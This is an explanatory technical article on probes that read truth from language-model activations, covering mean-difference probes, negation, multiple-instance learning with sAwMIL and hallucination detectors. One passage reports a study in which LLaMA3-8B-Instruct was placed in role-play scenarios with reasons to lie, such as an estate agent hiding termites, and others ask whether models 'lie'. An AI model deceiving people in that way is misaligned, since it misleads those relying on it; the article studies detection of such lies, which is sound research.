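# Weakly supervised multiple-instance probes for truth in language models

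## Reading truth from a model's activations

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to predict whether the model represents a statement as true. Researchers have published such probes since late 2022. Most of them read the vector that the model computes for one token, usually the last in the statement, and classify the statement as true or false. Multiple-instance probes read the vectors for all the tokens. They learn from one label for the whole statement, which is called weak supervision, so training has to find the few tokens that carry the signal. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) introduces the main example, sAwMIL (Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning), which is built from support vector machines, a standard kind of classifier.

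### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To compute these probabilities, the model turns each input token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between token positions, and a small neural network, which processes each position separately. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes the vectors as a stream in which each layer reads the current value, computes something from it and adds the result back. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) uses two models with 32 layers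 and 4,096 numbers per activation. In such a model, a ten-token statement yields 320 activations, and whoever builds a probe must choose which to read.

Models that generate text learn to predict each token from the ones before it. Designers block attention to later tokens because the model could otherwise simply copy the answer. An activation in such a model therefore depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. (Encoder models such as RoBERTa, which some early studies included, attend in both directions.) For example, the activations over "The city of Riga is in" are the same whether the statement ends in "Latvia" or "Estonia". The activation over "in" may well encode the model's prediction of a country, but it cannot encode whether the text then matches that prediction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call this opening stretch the pre-actualised part, and the tokens that complete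 the claim the actualised part.

A statement's last token, the closing full stop, is an obvious place to look for truth because its activations can draw on the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found some support for this. They ran LLaMA-2-13B on a prompt that ended in a false statement about a city, replaced single activations with those from a true version of the statement, and measured how far the output moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The activations that mattered were those over the city's name, those that directly encode the prediction, and those over the statement's final token and the punctuation after it.

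### Linear probes and the support vector machine

A linear probe computes a weighted sum. Write h for an activation, θ for a vector of weights of the same length and β for a constant. The score is

h·θ + β

where h·θ multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the products. The weight vector θ is the probe's direction: moving an activation along θ raises the score, and moving it at right angles to θ leaves the score alone. The points that score exactly zero form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and the same kind of flat divide in 4,096. The probe answers "true" on one side of it and "false" on the other.

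Suppose activations had only two entries, with θ = (3, 4) and β = −5. The point (3, 1) scores 9 + 4 − 5 = 8, which puts it on the true side, and the point (0, 0) scores −5, which puts it on the false side. Dividing the absolute value of each score by the length of θ, which is 5, gives the points' distances from the hyperplane, 1.6 and 1. A score is therefore a scaled distance, not a probability. Many people who build probes pass the score through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that this does not make the result match how often the probe is right.

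With thousands of dimensions and a few thousand statements, many different hyperplanes may separate the true from the false. A support vector machine (SVM) picks the one with the widest band of empty space around it. This band is the margin. Its edges lie where the score is +1 and −1, and its width is 2/‖θ‖, so a short θ means a wide margin. Since some examples may fall inside the band or beyond it, each one gets a slack ξ, the amount by which it misses its proper edge. For N activations hᵢ with labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, training solves:

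minimise ½‖θ‖² + (C/N) Σ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(hᵢ·θ + β) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

A true statement that scores 0.4 needs a slack of 0.6 because it is on the correct side but inside the margin. One that scores −0.5 needs a slack of 1.5 and counts as an error. The constant C sets how heavily slack is penalized, so a larger C leads to fewer violations but a narrower margin. The formula requires a label for every activation, which is awkward when only the sentence as a whole is labeled.

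### Why probe instead of asking

One could also put the statement in a prompt and ask the model whether it is true, but the answer varies with the wording. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave 16 open models, of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, a multiple-choice question in three versions: one with the words "correct" and "incorrect", one with "true" and "false", and one with the option numbers shuffled. In some cases these small changes shifted performance considerably. Models also favoured one label; Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct answered "false" far too often. When Azaria and Mitchell asked the older OPT-6.7b directly, its accuracy never rose above 52% on a test where guessing gives 50%. None of these models is large by current standards, so these figures may not hold for the largest ones. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the common probes did worse than prompting in some settings.

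The other reason for probing is that a model may represent something that its output does not show. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, expecting the model to continue the pattern. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of a probe on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result rests on one model, since the prefix failed to mislead most of the others. Li and colleagues report a gap of 40 percentage points in LLaMA-7B between a probe's accuracy at judging answers and the model's accuracy at producing them. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions written to attract common misconceptions. Some of that gap may arise because judging an answer is a different task from producing one.

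*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined whether models "lie" by sorting the disagreements between probes and outputs in GPT2-XL and GPT-J. The probes were more accurate than the outputs on all three datasets, by about one point on a set of yes-no search questions and, for GPT-J, by more than 20 points on a set of crowdsourced claims. But in most disagreements, either the probe or the model was unsure. Only the crowdsourced claims produced many cases where the model was confidently wrong and the probe confidently right, and the probes also made many errors on those claims. The probes also had labelled examples to learn from, which the models did not. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs, its direct answers were more accurate than the probe's on two of the three datasets.

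The results still support a more modest claim, that the probe and the output each carry some information the other lacks. A weighted average of the two was more accurate than the probe alone in four of six cases. For GPT-J on science questions, the average reached 90.5%, compared with 88.6% for the probe and 84.1% for the output.

### Three things a probe might track

When a probe labels a statement "true", the label can refer to three different properties. The first is truth in the world, which we can check in an atlas or a database. The second is support from the model's knowledge, meaning that the information it retained from training favours the statement. The third is what the model will output in reply to a given prompt.

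Whether a statement is true, what a model has learned about it, and what the model writes can easily differ. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad observe that Bissau may not have appeared in a model's training data, in which case the model has no information for or against the claim. A model that has learned a lot about Paris may still write that Paris is in Egypt when prompted for an incorrect answer. Marks and Tegmark use this example to distinguish compliance from truth.

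Most people who build truth probes want to measure what the model knows, but they train on labels that describe the world. Where the two differ, training pushes the probe towards the labeller's view. Marks and Tegmark reduce this problem by choosing statements that their models almost certainly have the information to judge, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four." They acknowledge that such uncontroversial statements don't separate "true" from "commonly believed". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add statements about invented cities, drugs and words, which no model can have learned about, and label them "neither".

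Output is easier to distinguish from the rest because one can measure the probability a model assigns to a text. For plain statements about cities, the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns correlates with truth at 0.85. When the statements contain the word "not", the correlation is −0.63. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the country the model ranks highest is France. Marks and Tegmark used this reversal as a test. They trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely endings in nonfactual text, then applied them to true and false statements. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability are negatively correlated. A probe that does well on such datasets must be using something besides probability.

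### The first probes

In December 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed a way to train a linear probe for truth without labels. They turned each yes-no question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in whether the answer reads "Yes" or "No", and trained the probe so that the probabilities of truth it assigns to the two texts add up to one without both settling at one half. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for prompting and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. However, truth may not be the only feature that differs between the two texts. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that after the method removes the difference in wording, the next most prominent difference need not be the knowledge sought.

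Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network with labels, rather than a linear probe. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, trained on five topics at a time and tested on the sixth. Accuracy averaged 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. All their training sentences were affirmative. According to *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that the classifier fails on negated sentences. This suggests that it had learned a feature that was only correlated with truth in the training set.

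Li and colleagues then used probes to change what a model writes. In June 2023 they fitted a separate linear probe to each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention step) at the last token. Many of the probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy. While the model generated an answer, they shifted the output of the best heads along a truthful direction, a technique called steering. This raised the share of truthful answers from Alpaca, a fine-tuned LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%, though stronger shifts made the answers somewhat less helpful. Later that year Marks and Tegmark introduced the mean-difference probe, whose direction runs from the average activation of false statements to that of true ones.

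Truth probes differ in which tokens they read, which labels they train on and which answers they allow. Li and colleagues and Marks and Tegmark read the activation at a single position at the end of the text and give it the label of the whole text. sAwMIL reads every token and starts training without assuming which tokens the label applies to. The probes of 2022 and 2023 all choose between true and false, even for a claim about a city absent from the training data. sAwMIL can also answer "neither", and it can abstain when the evidence doesn't support a single label.

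## The mean-difference probe

Training a mean-difference probe involves computing two averages and subtracting one from the other. Marks and Tegmark, who call it the mass-mean probe, wanted a direction they could use both to classify statements and to change a model's output. These two uses require slightly different versions of the calculation.

### From two averages to a score

The probe is trained on statements labelled true or false. The model processes each statement, and the probe uses a single activation h, taken at the last token in a chosen layer. Marks and Tegmark use the activation at the closing full stop rather than at the last word. At the last word, the main differences between activations sometimes came from the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

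Let μ⁺ be the average activation of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones. The direction is the difference between them:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

A feature with the same average in both classes cancels when the class means are subtracted. One could score each activation h by h·θ, where θ is the difference in means. But a large score may reflect ordinary variation rather than truth, because some entries of h vary much more than others and some rise and fall together.

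A covariance matrix records this variation. Its diagonal holds the variance of each entry, and the other cells show how each pair of entries varies together. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, who use the probe as a baseline for sAwMIL, compute one matrix for the n⁺ true statements and one for the n⁻ false ones, each around its own mean, and pool them:

Σ = [(n⁺ − 1)Σ⁺ + (n⁻ − 1)Σ⁻] / (n⁺ + n⁻ − 2)

Because each class varies around its own mean, the gap between the classes stays out of Σ. The probe then scores an activation along Σ⁻¹θ instead of θ:

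score = h·Σ⁻¹θ + β, with β = −½(s̄⁺ + s̄⁻)

Here s̄⁺ and s̄⁻ are the average values of h·Σ⁻¹θ over the true and the false statements. The intercept β places the zero point midway between them. Marks and Tegmark instead subtract the overall mean from the data and use no intercept, which is equivalent when the classes are equal in size.

Using Σ⁻¹ in this way amounts to whitening the data. Multiplying every activation by Σ^(−1/2) produces coordinates that are uncorrelated and have variance 1 within each class. In those coordinates, the score is the dot product of the activation and the difference between the means.

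In practice, Σ may have no inverse, because a covariance matrix estimated from fewer examples than dimensions is singular. The city dataset, for example, has 1,496 statements, while an activation in LLaMA3-8B has 4,096 entries, according to *Truth is Universal*. When Σ is singular, the probe needs a substitute for the inverse, such as a pseudoinverse or the inverse of Σ with a small constant added to its diagonal.

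### A worked example

Suppose activations have two entries that vary independently, with variances 4 and 0.25, so Σ = diag(4, 0.25). If μ⁺ = (2, 1) and μ⁻ = (0, 0), then θ = (2, 1). Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides the first entry by 4 and the second by 0.25, which gives Σ⁻¹θ = (0.5, 4). Before adding the intercept β, the average true statement scores 5 along either direction and the average false statement scores 0, so β is −2.5 in both cases.

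| Activation | Score along θ | Verdict | Score along Σ⁻¹θ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 6 + 0 − 2.5 = 3.5 | true | 1.5 + 0 − 2.5 = −1 | false |
| (0, 1) | 0 + 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 | false | 0 + 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 | true |

The two versions classify (3, 0) differently because they measure distance differently. Each assigns an activation to the class with the nearer mean. In ordinary distance, (3, 0) is much closer to the true mean, (2, 1), than to the false mean, (0, 0). But the first entry has a standard deviation of 2 and the second only 0.5. Measured in standard deviations, the point is 1.5 and 0 away from the false mean on the two entries, and 0.5 and 2 away from the true mean, so the false mean is nearer. The gap of 1 on the second entry counts for more than the gap of 3 on the first, because activations rarely vary that much on the second.

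The whitened probe is more accurate here if the activations in each class follow a normal distribution. With equal numbers of true and false statements, it would classify about 87% of them correctly, compared with 73% for the unwhitened probe.

### Linear discriminant analysis and the two versions

The whitened probe is the same as linear discriminant analysis, a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936. It follows from two assumptions: that activations in each class are normally distributed, and that both classes have the same covariance Σ. Taking the logarithm of how much likelier h is among true statements than among false ones gives

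h·Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻) − ½(μ⁺ + μ⁻)·Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

which is the score above with its intercept written out. Under these assumptions, and with equally common classes, no other classifier makes fewer errors, and a sigmoid would turn the score into a correct probability. Real activations need not satisfy the assumptions, so one cannot rely on either property.

Marks and Tegmark use the whitened version only for held-out statements from the probe's training dataset, and score along θ itself for other datasets. Sentences about cities may vary in different ways from comparisons of numbers, so a correction fitted to one could distort the other. They also use θ for steering, rescaled so that adding it raises the probe's score for the average false statement to that of the average true one. The algorithm in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's paper scores along Σ⁻¹θ in every case, so the two papers' transfer results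 come from different versions of the probe.

### The case against logistic regression

The usual way to train a linear probe is logistic regression, which passes the score through a sigmoid and adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs fit the labels as well as possible. The mean-difference probe needs no iterative fitting and has nothing to tune once the layer and token are chosen.

Marks and Tegmark had a further objection, which concerns features whose directions overlap with that of truth. Suppose that an activation is

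h = τ(1, 0) + f(1, 1)

where τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and f is some unrelated feature that ranges from −2 to 2 in both classes. Truth lies along (1, 0). But a true statement with f = −2 has the activation (−1, −2), which scores −1 along (1, 0) and so looks false. The direction (1, −1) avoids the problem, because the product of h and (1, −1) is always exactly τ. Logistic regression on separable data like these converges to the separator with the widest margin, which here is (1, −1).

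The direction (1, −1) is right for classification, but it isn't the direction along which the model represents truth. Adding (1, −1) to an activation raises the truth component by two units and lowers the unrelated feature by one. The difference between the class means is (2, 0), which points along truth alone. Whitening this difference tilts it back towards (1, −1) and gives a better boundary for classification, so the mean-difference method supplies both a truth direction and a classifier. Marks and Tegmark prove that for normally distributed classes with a common covariance Σ, logistic regression with unlimited data finds the direction Σ⁻¹θ, where θ is the difference between the class means. They found that mean-difference and logistic regression probes transferred about equally well in their larger models, but that θ was usually better for changing outputs.

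They also cite a theorem by Belrose and colleagues that if two classes have the same mean, no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess under any convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression. Projecting θ out of the activations makes the class means equal, which removes everything a linear probe could use. Projecting out any other single direction does not have this effect.

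The argument assumes that the unrelated feature f is also unrelated to truth in the training data. If f averaged 0.5 among true statements and −0.5 among false ones, the mean difference would be (3, 1), tilted towards f. In this toy case, logistic regression would still find (1, −1). A mean-difference probe therefore relies heavily on datasets in which true and false statements differ as little as possible apart from their truth.

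### Marks and Tegmark's datasets

Marks and Tegmark built most of their datasets from fixed templates, so that statements within a dataset vary little apart from their truth.

| Dataset | Contents | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of [city] is in [country]." | 1,496 |
| Negated cities | the same statements with "not" | 1,496 |
| Translations | "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'." | 354 |
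| Negated translations | the same statements with "not" | 354 |
| Larger than | "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven." | 1,980 |
| Smaller than | "Eighty-eight is smaller than ninety-five." | 1,980 |
| City conjunctions | two city statements joined by "and" | 1,500 |
| City disjunctions | two city statements joined by "or" | 1,500 |
| Companies | claims about companies, from Azaria and Mitchell's collection | 1,200 |
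| Common claims | claims written by GPT-3 and labelled by people | 4,450 |
| CounterFact | factual associations, such as the language a person spoke | 31,960 |
| Likely | nonfactual text with a likely or an unlikely last token | 10,000 |

For the city statements, Marks and Tegmark kept cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants and dropped city-states and names that several cities share. Each city appears in one true and one false statement. They sampled the countries for the false statements in proportion to how often each country appears in the true ones. Otherwise, a probe might do well by learning that sentences ending in "China" are usually true. Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the translations by hand and deleted words with several plausible meanings.

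Marks and Tegmark made each of the two statements in a conjunction true with probability 1/√2, about 0.71, so that half the conjunctions would be true while the two statements remained independent. If each statement were true with probability ½, only a quarter of the conjunctions would be true.

The claims about companies, the common claims and the CounterFact statements come from earlier work and are messier. The common claims include "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", labelled true. Marks and Tegmark used these three datasets only to test probes.

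### When a statement contains "not"

Balancing a dataset does not prevent a probe from learning a feature that correlates with truth throughout the dataset. In the city dataset, a true statement always pairs a city with its own country. A probe could learn to detect the association between city and country instead of truth, and the training data would contain no counterexamples. Inserting "not" reverses the relationship, since "The city of Paris is not in France" pairs Paris with its own country but is false.

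Marks and Tegmark saw signs of such a feature when they plotted activations from LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction separating true from false city statements was opposite to the one for their negations. In somewhat later layers the two directions were at right angles, and later still they lined up. They suggest that the model first represents something like close association and then a more abstract property closer to truth. Model size also seems to matter, since the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite in the 13B model but the same in the 70B model.

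Bürger and colleagues turned this pattern into an explicit model in *Truth is Universal*. They used six topics, each with an affirmative and a negated dataset, and read the last token at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. They approximate the activation of a statement from dataset i as

ĥ = μᵢ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

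where μᵢ is the dataset's average activation, τ is +1 for true and −1 for false, and p is +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated statements. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. Ordinary least squares finds the two vectors that bring ĥ closest to the actual activations.

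The formula explains why a probe trained on affirmative statements fails on negated ones. With p = +1, the difference between the true and false means is 2(t_G + t_P), so this is the direction the probe learns. Among negated statements, the difference is 2(t_G − t_P). Multiplying the two gives the gap that the probe sees between true and false negated statements:

4(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

If t_G and t_P are equally long, the gap is zero and the probe performs at chance on negated statements. If t_P is longer, the probe systematically misclassifies them. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves 2t_G. With balanced data, the mean-difference direction is therefore the same as the general truth direction up to length, so the probe's failure on negation comes mainly from its training data.

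Bürger and colleagues tested the two directions by learning them from all topics but one and applying them to the topic left out. They measured separation by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Along t_G, the AUROC was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along t_P, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as their two-direction model predicts. They found a similar pattern in five other language models, the largest of which was Gemma-2-27B. Adding conjunctions, disjunctions and German translations did not reveal another direction of comparable importance, though they claim only that there are at least two.

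Some statements have no clear polarity. The number comparisons separate along t_G but not along t_P, even though "larger" and "smaller" are opposites. This is one reason Bürger and colleagues prefer to describe the activations with t_G and t_P rather than with one truth direction for affirmative statements and another for negated ones.

### The TTPD probe

Finding t_G does not settle where to put the threshold. Affirmative and negated statements occupy somewhat different regions, so the best cut-off along t_G differs between them. Bürger and colleagues handle this with a probe called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), which they train on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements in four steps:

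1. Fit t_G by least squares, as above.
2. Train a logistic regression to distinguish affirmative from negated statements, ignoring truth. Its weights give a polarity direction **p**.
3. Project each training activation onto t_G and **p**, which reduces it to two numbers.
4. Train a second logistic regression to predict truth from those two numbers.

The polarity direction **p** records whether a statement is negated, whereas t_P records truth with a sign that negation flips. The last step uses **p** to raise or lower the threshold along t_G. TTPD does not use t_P after fitting, and Bürger and colleagues note that for Gemma-7B a classifier that also used t_P could be much more accurate.

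"Truth is Universal" compares TTPD with logistic regression and with a mean-difference probe that scores statements along θ and learns its intercept by logistic regression. All three were trained on both affirmative and negated statements. On topics left out of training, TTPD was right 93.9% of the time, logistic regression 94.6% and the mean-difference probe 92.2%, which is 1.7 percentage points below TTPD.

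The gaps between the probes were larger on lies that the model had produced. The researchers put LLaMA3-8B-Instruct into 26 role-playing scenarios, each with and without a reason to lie. In one, an estate agent is asked about bugs in a house with hidden termites. On 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies, TTPD was right 93.8% of the time, the mean-difference probe 90.5% and logistic regression 79%. This is consistent with the argument for finding a direction from averages rather than by optimising a boundary, but one author sorted all the replies by hand and the test covers a single model.

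When TTPD failed, the threshold was often the cause. TTPD made about 200 errors on the city statements, almost all of them false statements that it classified as true, even though t_G separated the two classes perfectly. A direction can therefore generalize to a new topic even when the threshold does not.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also test a probe they call TTPD, but its first step predicts labels from activations, whereas Bürger and colleagues predict activations from labels. For two classes, this change replaces a difference between averages with a whitened direction like that of linear discriminant analysis. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also subtract one overall mean rather than a separate mean for each dataset. Their TTPD scores therefore do not directly measure the probe that Bürger and colleagues proposed.

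### Two classes, one axis, one token

A mean-difference probe compares each activation with only two means, so it places every activation on one side or the other, even one that resembles neither class. In the worked example, the point (−5, 2) lies 3.5 standard deviations from the true mean on the first entry and 2 on the second, and it is also far from the false mean. Yet its whitened score is 3, higher than the average true statement's 2.5. The probe scores a sentence about an invented city in the same way, so a high score may mean only that the sentence is unusual.

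The method also puts truth and falsehood on a single axis. Swapping the labels turns θ into −θ, so any evidence for "true" is equally evidence against "false". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that this assumes the model's support for a statement and for its negation always add up to one, but both may be low for the earlier claim about Bissau. TTPD changes the threshold according to polarity, but it still classifies every statement as either true or false.

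One axis may not fit every setting. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) took the difference between activations for true and false completions of the same task, once with background text in the prompt and once without. In four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, the two differences were nearly at right angles in early layers and closest in the middle layers, but they never coincided. Text that contradicted what the model had learned turned the direction further than text that agreed with it. The prompts also told the model whether to support or refute the claim, so some of what Adarsh and colleagues measured may reflect that instruction rather than truth.

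Finally, the probe learns from only one token per statement. That works if the model gathers the relevant information at the full stop, but Marks and Tegmark found that LLaMA-2-70B did so for statements about cities and not for translations. In ordinary text, other words may also follow a claim. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad applied a mean-difference probe to every token of several texts, using Llama-3-8B, and it confidently labelled words such as "the" and "city" before the sentence had claimed anything. In one text, a question followed a false statement. The probe correctly labelled the statement false at the full stop, then switched to "true" at the question mark, with a score of 0.95 out of 1.

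## Labels for whole statements: multiple-instance learning

Multiple-instance learning (MIL) trains a classifier on groups of examples when only the groups have labels. Each example is an instance, and each group is a bag. A positive bag contains at least one positive instance, and a negative bag contains none. If yᵢ is 1 for a positive instance and 0 for a negative one, the label Y of a bag with n instances is

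Y = max(y₁, …, yₙ)

The training data contain Y but not the individual yᵢ.

The method began as a way to predict drug activity. A molecule can bend into many shapes, and it acts on a target if at least one of them fits. A laboratory test shows whether the molecule works but not which shape was responsible, so the molecule is a labelled bag and its shapes are unlabelled instances. *Rethinking Multiple-Instance Learning from Feature Space to Probability Space* (Du, Mao and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to two 1997 papers, one by Dietterich and colleagues and one by Maron and Lozano-Pérez. Later uses include finding cancer in microscope slides and unusual events in video.

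For a truth probe, the bag is a statement and the instances are the activations over its tokens at one layer. If the probe separates true statements from all others, "The city of Riga is in Latvia." is a positive bag of eight instances, counting each word and the full stop as one token. If the training data also contain "The city of Riga is in Estonia.", that statement is a negative bag, so all eight of its instances are negative. Its first six activations are identical to those of the true statement, so those six cannot be positive in the true statement either. The statement labels are therefore enough to narrow the possible positive instances to "Latvia" and the full stop, without any token labels.

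Du and colleagues note that MIL treats instances as independent and unordered. Tokens are ordered and depend on each other. For example, the activation over the full stop may contain information that the model copied from "Latvia". The definition still applies, because a positive bag may hold several positive instances. But we cannot tell from the label whether a signal arose at a given token or came from an earlier one.

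### Four ways to use one label

The Riga statement yields different training data depending on how one uses its label.

| Method | Training data from the statement | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | the activation over the full stop, labelled true | the probe never learns from the other seven activations |
| Averaging | the mean of all eight activations, labelled true | six of the eight carry no truth signal |
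| Copying the label | eight activations, each labelled true | six of them also occur in the Estonia statement, labelled false |
| MIL | one bag of eight activations, labelled true | training must find the positive instances |

For a linear probe, averaging the activations and then scoring the average gives the same result as scoring every token and averaging the scores. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes averaging activations, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes averaging scores. With both methods, the signal shrinks as the text gets longer. If truth adds 1 to the score of both "Latvia" and the full stop and nothing to the other scores, the average rises by 0.25. If the same two tokens were the only informative ones in a text of 200, it would rise by only 0.01.

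Copying a statement's label to every token creates contradictions. The activation over "Riga" is labelled true in one statement and false in the other, so no probe can fit both labels. Unbalanced data make this worse, since the probe may learn that "Riga" itself indicates truth.

### The case against the last token

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad count relying on the last token as one of three flawed assumptions behind earlier probes. In the Riga statement, the truth signal can first appear at "Latvia", so a probe that reads the full stop depends on the model carrying the signal forward intact.

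This is not guaranteed to happen, and Marks and Tegmark found that it did not for translations in LLaMA-2-70B. At the full stop, the model has to predict how the next sentence begins, and the truth of the previous sentence may not help much. If a later token needs that information, attention can fetch it directly from "Latvia". *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* makes a related argument for reading the whole sequence: each activation contains information from earlier tokens in a compressed and filtered form, so several positions together may hold more than any one of them.

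Ordinary text adds a further difficulty, because nobody knows in advance where a claim ends. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested SVMs trained on last tokens token by token, as they did the mean-difference probe. In a text that ended by asking whether the preceding claim was correct, the SVM for true statements gave high scores to "this", "is" and the question mark. The corresponding sAwMIL probes responded only to the actualised part, and they gave no label to a sentence that made no factual claim. These few chosen examples illustrate the failure but don't show how common it is.

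Probing only the last token can still work well for short statements that end with their claim. The full stop comes directly after the word that determines whether the statement is true, so the signal has to travel only one token. The TTPD probe, which reads only the last token, did well even on topics left out of its training. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that a three-class SVM trained on last tokens performed comparably to sAwMIL when they evaluated both on the last token.

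Reading more tokens doesn't always help, either. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares several ways of pooling tokens on TruthfulQA answers and on the sentiment of reviews. One variant, which fitted a direction to averaged activations and then took the highest score of any token, never did better than reading the last token. However, none of the variants fitted a direction to the activations at all positions, and activations in mid-sentence have different averages and a different spread from those at the end. The comparison therefore shows that one cannot simply apply a probe to tokens it was not trained on, but it does not test training on all of them.

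### What the mask adds

sAwMIL is trained with stronger supervision than one label per statement, because each statement also comes with a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which tokens belong to the actualised part. For the Riga statement, the mask marks "Latvia" and the full stop. When training later assigns labels to individual tokens, only tokens inside the mask can become positive.

If we know only that at least one of the eight tokens is positive, there are 2⁸ − 1 = 255 possible ways to label them. The mask leaves two tokens, which reduces this to 2² − 1 = 3: "Latvia" alone, the full stop alone, or both. For this statement, then, the mask provides most of the information about where the signal is.

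This matters more where an early word happens to correlate with true statements and the data lack close pairs. In the Latvia and Estonia statements, for example, the shared opening already rules out the first six tokens. To measure what the bags contribute beyond the mask, one could compare sAwMIL with an ordinary SVM trained to treat every masked token in a true statement as positive. One could also train sAwMIL without the mask.

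The mask takes almost no work to make for template sentences, since the position of the country or the disease is known. In a biography or a news report, somebody would have to decide where each claim is complete, which is close to labelling tokens by hand. Once trained, the probe needs no mask and scores every token of a new text in the same way.

Some detectors rely on labels for individual tokens. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) uses answers in which each token is tagged as safe, as the start of a hallucination (a claim that a model makes up or gets wrong) or as the continuation of one. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) also trains a small network on activations to flag hallucinated tokens as the model writes. sAwMIL needs less information about each token, because its mask shows only where a signal may appear, not which tokens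 have it.

### Texts that mix true and false claims

The bag assumption suits statements that make one claim. "Riga is in Latvia and Tallinn is in Norway" makes two, and the statement is false because the second claim is false. When a probe is trained to separate true statements from the rest, this statement is a negative bag, in which no token should be positive. Training would therefore push the probe towards scoring the activation at "Latvia" as negative, even though "Latvia" completes a true claim and its activation may carry the signal the probe is supposed to find.

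A probe for false statements doesn't have this problem. For that probe, the sentence is a positive bag, and "Norway" is the positive instance the definition requires. One false claim makes a conjunction false, but all its claims must be true for it to be true. When claims are joined by "or", the assumption instead fits the probe for true statements, because one true claim makes the whole statement true.

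One remedy would be to give each text two labels, one for whether it contains a true claim and one for whether it contains a false claim. Both probes could then learn from mixed texts, but someone would have to check each claim. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad avoid the issue by using only simple statements that relate two things, and acknowledge that it is unclear how sAwMIL behaves when a text contains several facts.

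A probe that classifies a text by its highest-scoring token is more likely to produce a false alarm on a longer text. Suppose each uninformative token has a 0.1% chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. A statement of eight tokens then produces a false alarm about 0.8% of the time, and a text of 1,000 tokens about 63% of the time. Real scores are not independent, since neighbouring activations share information, but a threshold chosen on short statements may still be too low for long ones.

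### Hallucination detectors that select tokens

People who build hallucination detectors face the same problem with model-generated answers. The correctness label applies to the whole answer, but the error may be in a single name or date. The bag assumption fits this task well if "positive" means that the answer contains a hallucination, because correct claims elsewhere in the answer do not affect the label. The labels must still be accurate, because if the judge overlooks the only error in a long answer, a positive bag enters the training data as a negative one.

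Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, introduced a detector of this kind called HaMI. It learns from one label per answer, without a mask. A small neural network scores each token, and HaMI keeps the k highest scores in an answer of l tokens, where

k = ⌊0.1·l⌋ + 1

An answer of 20 tokens therefore contributes three. Let s⁺ be the average of the selected scores in a hallucinated answer and s⁻ the average in a correct one. Training minimises

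1 − s⁺ + s⁻

together with a penalty on differences between the scores of neighbouring tokens. In a correct answer, the selected tokens are the ones that the network is most likely to mistake for hallucinations, so training concentrates on its worst errors there. The selection changes as the network improves. HaMI thus learns which tokens to read at the same time as it learns how to read them.

The full version also uses information from outside the activations. It samples several answers to the same question, computes the share P that agree in meaning with the answer under test, and multiplies each activation by 1 + λP, where λ controls how much this agreement counts. Niu and colleagues tested both versions on four question-answering datasets with three models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. The full version's AUROCs ranged from 0.774 to 0.903.

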